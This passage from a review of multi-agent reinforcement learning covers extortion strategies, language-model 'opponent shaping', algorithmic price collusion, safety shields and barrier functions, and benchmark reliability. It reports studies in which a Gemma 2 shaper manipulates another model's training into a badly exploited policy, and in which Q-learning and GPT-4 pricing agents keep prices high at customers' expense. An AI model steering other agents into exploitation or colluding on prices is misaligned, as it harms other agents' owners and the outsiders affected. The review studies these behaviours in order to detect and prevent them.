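whatever Y does. The number χ is the extortion factor. For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after X cooperated alone, 7/26 after Y cooperated alone, and 0 after mutual defection. Y's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns Y 1.91 and X 3.73. A learner that simply climbs its own reward will tend to end up there, because 1.91 is better than 1. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with χ = 1.

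Extortion does poorly against itself, since two extortioners who meet end up with 1 each. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, also identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns most by reducing χ to 1. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The defence works only if the player keeps to the strategy and accepts lower earnings until the extortioner adapts. According to Chen and Fu, people often refuse unfair terms. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that in long games where people knew their opponent was a computer, more than half of the extortionate strategies ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation pays.

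### Language models that shape and adapt

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's training just by playing against it. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each answered with a single token, such as C or D. They played five 20-round games in a row, with five such series running in parallel. The opponent updated its weights after every game, while the steering model, or "shaper", updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt included a running count of each outcome.

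In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so training had left it with a policy far worse than the simplest alternative. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past outcomes did not have the same effect. Opponents fared no better when they started out either more inclined or less inclined to cooperate.

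Shaping also helped both players in some games. In the stag hunt, players earn most by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt a hare alone. Two ordinary learners chose hares in 90% of runs and earned an average reward of 1.30, while players in a pair with a shaper earned 3.96 each. The shaper also brought about mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when the researchers changed its reward so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. How the shaper used its influence therefore depended on the reward its owner chose. These results come from one small model in games with two moves, and the final tests used the same pairs that had trained together. They don't show how a shaper would do against a larger model or one that can negotiate.

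In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without a special mechanism for shaping each other's learning. Their agents were sequence models, which choose each move based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. These agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. When the researchers told agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed strategies, training ended in mutual defection.

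The researchers then reproduced the process in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They froze that agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more, first within games and then through the updates to their weights. In this account, agents learn to cooperate because they can be exploited.

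### Does training agents to cooperate make a system safer?

A developer might argue that agents trained to cooperate will make a shared system safer, whoever owns them. The argument assumes that:

- the agents recognise cooperation when they meet it;
- other agents cannot exploit them;
- other owners adopt compatible algorithms;
- the cooperation also benefits people outside the group, or at least does them no harm.

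The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could tell partners apart using only their moves, which is good evidence for recognition in simple games. But every move in the prisoner's dilemma is either cooperation or defection, whereas a rival's low price or a car's sudden lane change could mean several things. If one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a single move, they begin to take turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from −1 to −1.5 until another mistake ends the cycle. Chen and Fu note that win-stay, lose-shift copes better with errors, but a developer would still have to test recognition in the setting where the agents will work.

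The best argument that learners can resist exploitation is that some strategies limit the damage. Tit-for-tat suffers at most one more unilateral defection than its partner, and strategies that refuse to yield make extortion unprofitable. Freezing a policy prevents other agents from shaping it through its updates, but not within a game. The agent that learned to adapt to fixed strategies had frozen weights when its successor extorted it. Training away exploitable adaptation might also remove cooperation if, as Weis and colleagues argue, that adaptation is what leads agents to cooperate.

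Foerster and colleagues argued that owners would adopt LOLA out of self-interest, because it scores higher than naive learning against both a naive partner and another LOLA agent. But by the same reasoning, an owner should prefer M-FOS, which scores highest in every column of the table above. If every owner switched to M-FOS, their agents would cooperate again, but owners who switched late would lose heavily in the meantime.

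Owners may not be safe even if they choose the same algorithm. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each gains a little by going straight if the other swerves. If both go straight, they lose 100 points each. LOLA agents go straight to try to make their partner swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. *COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner is another LOLA agent.

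Cooperation often helps outsiders, but it can also harm them, and the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma leaves them out. If two delivery robots settle who goes first, the people waiting behind them benefit too. Cartel pricing, which Press and Dyson name as one of the behaviours the game describes, harms customers. Suppose two shops earn 1 each at low prices and 3 each at high prices, while the benefit to their customers falls from 8 to 2. An evaluation that counts only the shops would show an improvement from 2 to 6, although the total for everyone falls from 10 to 8. Training the shops' agents to reciprocate would make this outcome more likely.

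### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can reach high prices without communicating or being told to collude. Two simulated firms sold similar products and chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each firm used Q-learning, a value-based method, with its estimates stored in a table. Each program remembered both firms' last prices and, for each of the 225 possible combinations of those prices, estimated the value of choosing each of the 15 prices next, which made 3,375 estimates. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

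The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit under competition and πᴹ the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It was lower with three or four firms, but still substantial.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues found signs of genuine collusion. After one firm cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, made only modest extra profits. In about half of one representative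 set of runs, each firm's strategy was a best reply to the other's.

Other researchers put more weight on flaws in the algorithm. *Learning to Charge More* cites work that attributes high prices to too little exploration. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) gives evidence that they arise because Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, and proves that updating all the estimates together prevents collusion in one class of algorithms. The remedy depends on the cause. Better learning should remove accidental high prices, because a more capable program would discover that cutting its price is profitable, but it may strengthen genuine collusion.

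### The dispute over learning time

In a typical setting, the pricing programs took 850,000 periods to settle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that each period must be long enough for customers to respond to the new price. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, so 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Yet margins at competing German stations rose within a couple of years of adopting pricing software. Critics have used this mismatch to question both the simulations and the field evidence. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but noted that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle.

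Frick tested whether a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, would be faster. It represents prices as continuous, so what it learns about one price also informs its estimates for nearby ones. In 100 simulated markets, it reached prices above the competitive level within about 50,000 periods, or just under six years if each period lasts an hour. The average profit gain was about 30%, much less than with Q-learning. To test for collusion, Frick forced one firm to undercut the other for one period. In 36% of these tests, the cut did not pay.

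That percentage indicates collusion only in combination with high prices, since it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from a cut. Frick also reports that proximal policy optimisation reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months. It charged high prices whatever the rival did, without any punishment. Most economists would not call this collusion, but customers would pay the high prices until one of the firms learned to undercut the other.

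Slow learning can also prolong the harm from collusion. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that Q-learners without memory should eventually return to competitive prices in a class of markets, but the time this takes grows extremely fast as the learners give more weight to future profits.

The assumption that all firms use the same algorithm may matter more than the speed of learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that many earlier results depend on symmetry between the firms and on letting the programs explore as much as they need. A review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes a test in which a faster learner that uses a neural network exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. The firms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also faced the same rival throughout, so their high prices may depend on strategies that a new competitor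 would not share.

### Language-model sellers and the law

Language models weaken the objection about learning time because they can draw on information about markets from their training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes to their instructions affected how high prices rose. Further tests suggested that a tendency to avoid price wars helped keep prices high. A developer could therefore unintentionally raise prices for customers through the wording of a prompt.

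Calvano and colleagues observe that competition law is poorly suited to such cases because it typically targets explicit agreements. Recent American law has focused on software that competitors share. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that rival hotels' separate agreements to license the same pricing software were not in themselves an unlawful restraint of trade. A California law in force since January 2026 bars firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting its prices. New York has also restricted landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. Two sellers that train separate programs and share no data would probably fall outside both state laws.

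### Tests that tell these cases apart

Testers can detect exploitation from the participants' scores, but to distinguish useful cooperation from collusion, they also need to measure the effects on outsiders.

| Participants' scores | Outsiders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All low | Any result | Conflict or miscoordination |
| One high, another below what it could guarantee itself | Any result | Exploitation |
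| All high | No worse off | Beneficial cooperation |
| All high | Worse off | Collusion, or high prices through faulty learning |

To test for exploitation, developers can train an exploiter much as they would train an attacker against a team. If the agent will keep learning in use, it must also keep learning during the test, because M-FOS and the language-model shaper both worked by influencing their partners' updates. If its weights are frozen, the exploiter needs games or conversations long enough for the agent to adapt within them. The test should use more than one search method, since only one of the two that Lu and colleagues tried could exploit LOLA. At a minimum, the agent should earn the score it could guarantee itself whatever the exploiter does. An agent that earns 0.10 when constant defection would earn at least 1 has failed, even if developers can't tell how it was exploited.

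Tests with mixed algorithms should pair the agent with every kind of learner that other owners might use, including slower and faster ones, fixed extortioners and separately trained copies of itself. Testers should report both sides' scores for each pairing, because an average of −1.3 could mean that both agents got −1.3 or that one got −0.5 and the other −2.1. They should also vary which agent starts and from what policy. In chicken, LOLA scored 0.87 against an M-FOS agent that started at random, but −1.5 against one that had learned how to start.

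To measure harm to outsiders, testers have to decide in advance who might be affected and what to compare their situation with. For pricing agents, the comparison could be what customers would pay at competitive prices. For traffic controllers owned by neighbouring cities, it could be the delay on roads that neither city manages. If customers do worse, testers can force one pricing agent to cut its price to help explain why. If the other agents retaliate and prices then return to a high level, that points to collusion, while no response suggests that the agents have failed to learn. Replacing one seller's agent with a separately trained one would show whether prices stay high when a new competitor arrives, a question that Frick leaves to future work.

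These experiments require access to the pricing software. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes and that firms typically don't disclose how their programs work. A regulator that sees only the prices may be able to show that customers pay more after firms adopt the software, but would struggle to establish which of these explanations is correct.

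## Hard limits on learned behaviour and what they guarantee

Testing can show that a team of agents might do something dangerous, but it does not stop them from doing it once deployed. To prevent this, developers can limit what the agents are allowed to do, whatever they have learned. The strength of such a limit depends first on whether it applies at every step or only on average.

### Penalties, averages and limits at every step

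The simplest approach is to subtract points from the reward for each unsafe event. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short cut that earns one extra point per trip but leads to a collision once in 1,000 trips, and the robot loses 500 points for each collision. It then loses half a point per trip on average, which is less than it gains, so a perfectly trained robot takes the short cut. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would average ten collisions a day.

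A penalty above 1,000 points would reverse the choice, if training estimated such a rare event correctly. But large penalties can also lead agents to abandon their task. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents to cross small grid maps and steadily raised the penalty for colliding. With independent learners, no penalty guaranteed that collisions would stop, and on two of the four maps the agents learned to stop trying to reach their targets.

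The second approach sets a separate limit c on the average cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le c,$$

where C is the cost of a step, such as 1 for a collision. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If the limit is one collision in 500 trips, the robot that takes the short cut uses only half of its allowance. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) set limits of one and six collisions per 100-step episode. During training the average cost settled near each limit, not at zero.

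Averaging over a team can also hide who is harmed. In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) penalise signals that keep a light green for too long or skip a light too many times in a row, and they average these violations over all lights and junctions. In a network of nine junctions with 12 lights each, a single light that always broke the rule would raise the average by less than one percentage point, so drivers on one side street could wait indefinitely while the network stayed within a 1% limit.

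A limit enforced at every step rules out the unsafe event itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the check that such methods share. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves at least one action that also passes. Without the second condition, a robot could drive at full speed towards a wall until it was too late to brake. The check may reject some harmless actions, but it must never accept a dangerous one, so it needs a model that covers everything the real system might do. Where no such model exists, only the weaker approaches are available.

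### Action masking and the need for coordination

Action masking applies the check before the agent chooses. A program finds the actions that pass, and the policy picks among them. If the system starts in a state with at least one action that passes, it stays safe as long as the model remains accurate and sensing errors stay within known bounds.

The guarantee may also cover less than the word "safe" suggests. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" safety, which doesn't cover unavoidable accidents caused by others, so a robot that has stopped correctly and is then hit by a forklift counts as safe.

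A central mask for a team has to cover joint actions, and nine traffic signals with eight phases each have about 134 million of them. Separate masks would cover only 72 individual actions, but each mask then needs an assumption about what the other agents will do.

Suppose two robots are driving side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane aisle, and each finds a box in its way. Each can brake or move into the empty middle lane.

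| | Right robot brakes | Right robot moves over |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot brakes** | Safe, both stuck | Safe, right robot passes |
| **Left robot moves over** | Safe, left robot passes | Collision |

If each mask is designed on the assumption that the other robot will brake, it allows its robot into the middle lane, and the two robots avoid the boxes but collide with each other. If each mask has to be safe whatever the other robot does, it forbids the middle lane, and both robots stay stuck. Neither mask can ensure on its own that exactly one robot passes, because that depends on what both robots do.

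*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem with contracts. A contract assigns each agent a promise, such as "the right robot stays out of the middle lane until the left robot has passed". Before training, a program checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule and that the agents will always have actions that keep them. The left robot's mask can then allow the move. Training picks the approved contract that yields the highest team reward.

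In three of the six simulated environments, separate masks could not enforce the chosen safety rule without a contract. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Without a contract, a mask has to allow for a holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If the holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through. But finding usable contracts takes a long search. In the largest tasks, the program considered up to 12,001 candidates and approved at most 390. The guarantee also depends on every agent keeping its promise, which a broken robot or another vendor's agent might not do.

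### Shielding

A shield checks the agents' chosen actions and replaces the unsafe ones. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "two robots are never in the same cell".
2. A program turns the rule into a monitor, which tracks whether a sequence of events has broken it.
3. Engineers supply a rough model of how actions change the situation, for instance how they change the distance between two robots.
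4. The program combines the monitor and the model into a game against the environment, and finds every state from which the shield can keep the rule for ever.
5. In use, the shield passes on any joint action that leads to one of these states. Otherwise it substitutes one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

If a robot tries to enter a neighbouring cell occupied by another robot, the shield makes it stay where it is. During training, the shield also gives it a small penalty.

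The team never breaks the rule, even early in training, as long as the shield receives the true joint state and its model is correct about everything relevant to safety. The model can omit much else. But a single shield has to monitor and correct every agent at every step, which brings back the central controller that decentralised execution was meant to avoid.

The work of building a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they divided the space into blocks with one shield each, and agents needed permission to cross between blocks. In two tasks with four agents trained by MADDPG, this prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. But waiting at the borders can reduce the reward.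 On one two-agent map, the average reward was 74 with a central shield and 38 with divided shields.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that the usual way of building a shield often fails beyond 10,000 states, and that assembling one from smaller shields raises this limit about a hundredfold. If each robot can be in any of 100 cells, two robots already have 10,000 joint positions, so a hundredfold increase allows only one more robot. Larger fleets need some way to ignore interactions between robots that are far apart. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes one option, which is to merge agents' shields only when the agents come close to each other.

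### Control barrier functions

Masks and shields suit agents that choose from a list. For continuous commands, such as steering or braking, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The command u must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}+L_f h(x,t)+L_g h(x,t)\,u\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(x,t).$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes in state x. The first term covers anything that varies with time, such as a moving obstacle, L_f h is the change due to the system's own motion, and L_g h·u is the change due to the command. The inequality lets the margin h shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h approaches zero. If the inequality always holds, h is at least h(0)e^(−κt) after time t, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays inside.

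For example, let h be the gap between two robots minus a minimum of 1 metre, with κ = 0.5 per second. When the robots are 9 metres apart, the gap may shrink at up to 4 metres per second. At 3 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre the robots may not get any closer. A filter enforces the limit by replacing the policy's command with the nearest permitted one.

This calculation assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, show that limited braking makes some violation of the inequality unavoidable, however heavily the controller penalises it. They compensate with a larger safety margin. The method also needs a good model of the robots' motion, and sensing errors must be small enough for the margin to cover.

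Barrier functions scale better than shields because each robot needs only about one inequality per neighbour, and ten robots have 45 pairs to keep apart. But robots with separate filters still need a rule for sharing each limit. Suppose two robots are allowed to approach each other at up to 1 metre per second. If each filter treats the other robot as stationary, both robots can drive forward at 1 metre per second and close the gap twice as fast as allowed. Limiting each robot to 0.5 metres per second towards the other fixes this, as long as both follow the rule.

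### Communicating cars with a safety layer

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier-function shield on physical cars at one-tenth scale. They trained the driving policies in the CARLA simulator and ran them on the cars without further training. Each car's policy picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or braking, and the shield corrects the resulting command. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

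The cars send each other their positions and speeds over Wi-Fi five times a second. Smith and colleagues measured delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds, but expect 50 to 200 on public networks. They therefore trained the policies with delayed messages and widened the shield's margins to allow for old information. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a 200-millisecond delay makes the reported gap 4 metres too long.

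The table shows collisions on a miniature three-lane highway with zero, one and two obstacles.

| System | No obstacle | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, trained with delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, trained with delays, no communication | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier barrier-function system, trained without delays | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No shield, trained with delays | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

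On a two-lane oval, cars with and without a shield had no collisions, and the shielded cars finished slightly sooner. However, Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs each count covers, so the zeros cannot be turned into a collision rate.

The simulations were larger, with 50 test episodes for each system. When messages arrived two steps late, there were 42 collisions without the shield and 2 with it. The paper describes the shield as a formal guarantee, but a guarantee covers only cases that meet its assumptions, and the two collisions show that some simulated cases did not meet them. The policy trained on delays varying between zero and five steps had no collisions when tested on delays in the same range.

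Communication also reduced how often the shield intervened, from 18.7% of the time to 11.4%. Operators can monitor the intervention rate for signs of trouble.

### Probabilistic model checking

Model checking calculates how likely a finished joint policy is to break a rule, but it does not restrict the agents. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes the general technique and its extension to agents with different goals. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) applies it to cooperative teams.

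Engineers first write a model of the environment that lists its states and the probability of each outcome. Starting from the initial state, a program runs every agent's network to get its action and adds only the states that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Because the policies are fixed, the result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. A model checker can then calculate the probability of an event, such as a collision or one train arriving before another.

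Following only the team's own choices saves a great deal of work. One of the test environments was a factory in which four agents schedule jobs on machines that sometimes break down. The full model has 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and an ordinary check ran out of memory. The trained team could reach only about 11,600 states while trying to finish its jobs, and checking them took 2 hours and 20 minutes. The team had a 58% chance of finishing all its jobs and a 22% chance that two machines would take the same job at once. (Gross and colleagues were testing the method and had not tried to train the best possible team.)

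They then added an attacker that changed each observed value by up to 0.1. They also added denoisers, which are networks trained to restore the original observations. Besides the factory, they tested three trains on a small rail network and three "dining philosophers", who share forks and must neither starve nor reach for the same fork.

| Failure | Neither | Attack only | Denoisers only | Both |
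|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: two machines take the same job | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Factory: money runs out | 0.4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trains: not all arrive | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Philosophers: starvation or fork clash | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The denoisers undid the attack in the factory and railway cases, but in the philosophers case they made failure certain even without an attack. A defence can make a working team fail, so developers need to check the team with its defences in place.

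These probabilities have no sampling error, but they apply to the real team only if the breakdown rates and everything else in the model are right. The method requires that the agents' observations together contain enough information to determine the next joint action, and that each agent act on its current observation alone, which excludes policies with memory. If a policy chooses actions at random, the method checks only the most likely one, so it could miss a rare dangerous action. The results cover only the attack that Gross and colleagues modelled.

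The computation required again grows exponentially with the number of agents. With two actions each, 18 philosophers have 262,144 joint actions in every state. Eighteen was the largest team the method could handle, while the ordinary check failed at 11.

### Does a guard make the learned policy's quality irrelevant?

Learned controllers already run behind fixed safety guards in the field, such as those that set speed limits on a highway in Nashville. A developer might argue that the quality of the policy no longer matters if the guard is sound, because the guard will block any dangerous action.

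Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined the same safety filter with each of three policies in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*. In 1,000 simulated trials without obstacles, a team of robots had to move the centre of its formation to a target.

| Policy | Collisions without filter | Targets reached without filter | Targets reached with filter |
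|---|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues' own | 1.4% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Multi-agent soft actor-critic | 8.9% | 58% | 67.7% |
| MADDPG | 57.7% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

The filter prevented every collision in the tests, but the weakest policy still ran out of time in about 90% of trials, largely because the filter kept stopping the robots. The tests also don't prove that the filter will always prevent collisions, since its planning calculation penalises robots for getting close but doesn't enforce a strict minimum distance.

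A good policy can also get stuck. Dawood and colleagues trained their own policy with three robots, then used it on larger teams. There were still no collisions, but time-outs rose from 1% with three robots to 30% with eight. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that a filter can guarantee safety without guaranteeing that the task gets finished.

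Deadlock is a common reason that robots with safety filters fail to complete their tasks. Suppose two robots meet head-on, each with its target behind the other. Each policy commands its robot forward and each filter correctly cancels the command, so both stand still. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) describes this as a balance of forces and proves that it occurs exactly at the boundary of the safe set. In a warehouse, a stalled pair only delays orders, but a rescue team or a car on a motorway may be in danger if it can't move.

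Designers can prevent deadlock by treating the robots differently. In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023), two robots at a doorway adjust their speeds until one moves twice as fast as the other, and the faster robot goes first. Rostomyan and colleagues set how much each robot yields to each of the others, and give conditions under which these settings rule out deadlock.

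Guards can also take a team into situations it never met in training. If a guard stops a robot halfway through a turn, its policy must continue from a position it would never have chosen, and its teammates must react to an unexpected move. Training with the guard switched on reduces this problem. In Dawood and colleagues' experiments, it also cut the training needed to hold formation from about 4,000 episodes to 1,000. But the policy may come to depend on the guard. Dawood and colleagues penalised their policy for relying on the guard during training, yet it still collided in 1.4% of trials when they switched the guard off. Developers should therefore test the policy and guard together, and repeat the tests if they change either one.

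Finally, the guard may rely on the same sensor as the policy. Suppose the two robots that must stay at least 1 metre apart have a range sensor that reads 2 metres too long. When they touch, the guard still calculates that they have a metre to spare. In Smith and colleagues' cars, the policy and the shield work from the same delayed information, so both use any false position a neighbour sends. A bumper switch or a second rangefinder would give the guard some independence. Testers can measure that independence by feeding the same false reading to the policy and the guard at once, and should count unfinished tasks as well as collisions.

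## How much simulated testing can show

Developers test most teams in simulators, where they can run thousands of episodes without hurting anyone. A benchmark is a fixed set of simulated tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Researchers usually train an algorithm several times, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), and run test episodes with each trained team. The benchmark score is the average reward or success rate over those episodes, so it measures how well the algorithm's policies do overall on those tasks. But someone deploying a team needs to know how often one particular joint policy will fail under stated operating conditions.

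### Tasks that need little teamwork

The best-known benchmark for cooperative learning is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the video game's built-in opponent. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose agents received only their own index number and the current time step. On several maps, these teams won as often as teams with full observations. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. Every battle on a map began with the same units in the same places, so the agents could memorise a sequence of moves.

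SMACv2, the replacement, draws the units and starting positions at random, and the memorising agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Agents now have to react to what they see, but they may still not need anything that only a teammate knows. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked 37 scenarios for this dependence by measuring whether one agent's history helped to predict another agent's actions once the second agent's own history was taken into account. It did in six of nine maps modelled on SMAC and in two of three modelled on SMACv2, so there is no sign that the redesign made private information matter more. Memory improved the score in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. These findings describe what two common algorithms learned, and a stronger algorithm might make more use of memory.

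*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents that score well together in simulation can do much worse with new partners. In one experiment, four agents each chose an action and earned points for predicting the others' choices. "Blind" agents, which observed nothing, scored about 9, compared with 10 for agents with observations and memory, because all the agents had settled into predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed rules, every version's score fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. Agents with memory learned to watch their partners when they trained with rule-following partners whose behaviour they could not know in advance.

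A task can also require teamwork and still reward agents that don't cooperate. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) used a grid world where an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. They generated layouts and used a logic solver to prove that no team could finish them within a set number of steps without this help. On unseen layouts of this kind, at most 29.4% of agents reached an exit on average, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts. The agents earned rewards for individual exits, so their scores could rise without cooperation. Reports should therefore give the whole team's success rate separately from partial credit.

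### Few training runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured this variation with single agents playing 26 Atari games. They trained five algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to simulate the results of a typical paper, which uses 3 to 10 runs. Scores varied so much by chance that one algorithm was probably better than a rival with a better published score. Reliable comparisons of median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs, and few research groups had the computing power for that many.

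Researchers with fewer runs can at least report the uncertainty. For n runs with mean score x̄ and standard deviation s, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the simple 95% confidence interval

$$\bar{x}\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. The interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean for three runs, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. Many papers plot a band of one standard deviation instead, which for three runs makes the average look two and a half times as certain as it is.

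In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and so gave a narrower interval than all 20 runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, finds that a common type of interval is untrustworthy with fewer than 100 runs per task.

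A developer who deploys one frozen policy must run the safety tests on that exact policy, but does not need a precise average over training runs.

### Unequal tuning

A new learning method can appear better than an old one because its designers tuned its settings more carefully. In one *CRAX* task, lowering the clip setting ε of proximal policy optimisation from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81. They then outscored a fourth method that had been beating them.

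In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among methods that train teams from recorded data. Without separate tuning for each task, their simple baselines matched or beat the best published results on 35 of 47 datasets. They also found that five papers used nearly the same name for very different baseline algorithms. Papers don't always give enough detail to judge whether tuning was equal. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025), for example, describes a grid search over settings for the rival methods but a step-by-step search for its own.

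### Reporting standards and recent practice

Agarwal and colleagues recommended that researchers report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. To show the uncertainty, they recommended bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by resampling the observed runs many times and measuring how much the result varies.

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) adapted these recommendations to teams. They reviewed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They also showed that the choice of tasks can change a comparison between algorithms. In an earlier study, QMIX beat VDN over all 14 SMAC maps taken together, but the difference disappeared over six of those maps. Their protocol calls for ten training runs, interquartile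 means with 95% intervals, a fixed set of tasks and an equal computing budget for tuning every method.

Practice since then has been mixed. In their audit of 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues used ten runs, interquartile means and 95% intervals, and tuned the settings for each scenario. *MARPO* (2025) reports standard deviations over three runs for its main football results and five for a StarCraft comparison. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues used five runs and 75% intervals. With five runs, a 75% interval is only about half as wide as a 95% interval.

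The main finding of Papadopoulos and colleagues is still a useful warning, because some differences were probably too large to be due to chance. MASER, a method that did well on SMAC, scored 0.01 or less in all seven versions of a foraging task, while a simpler actor-critic method scored above 0.5 in six of them. However, the researchers mostly kept settings from earlier work and did not tune the methods extensively for the new tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

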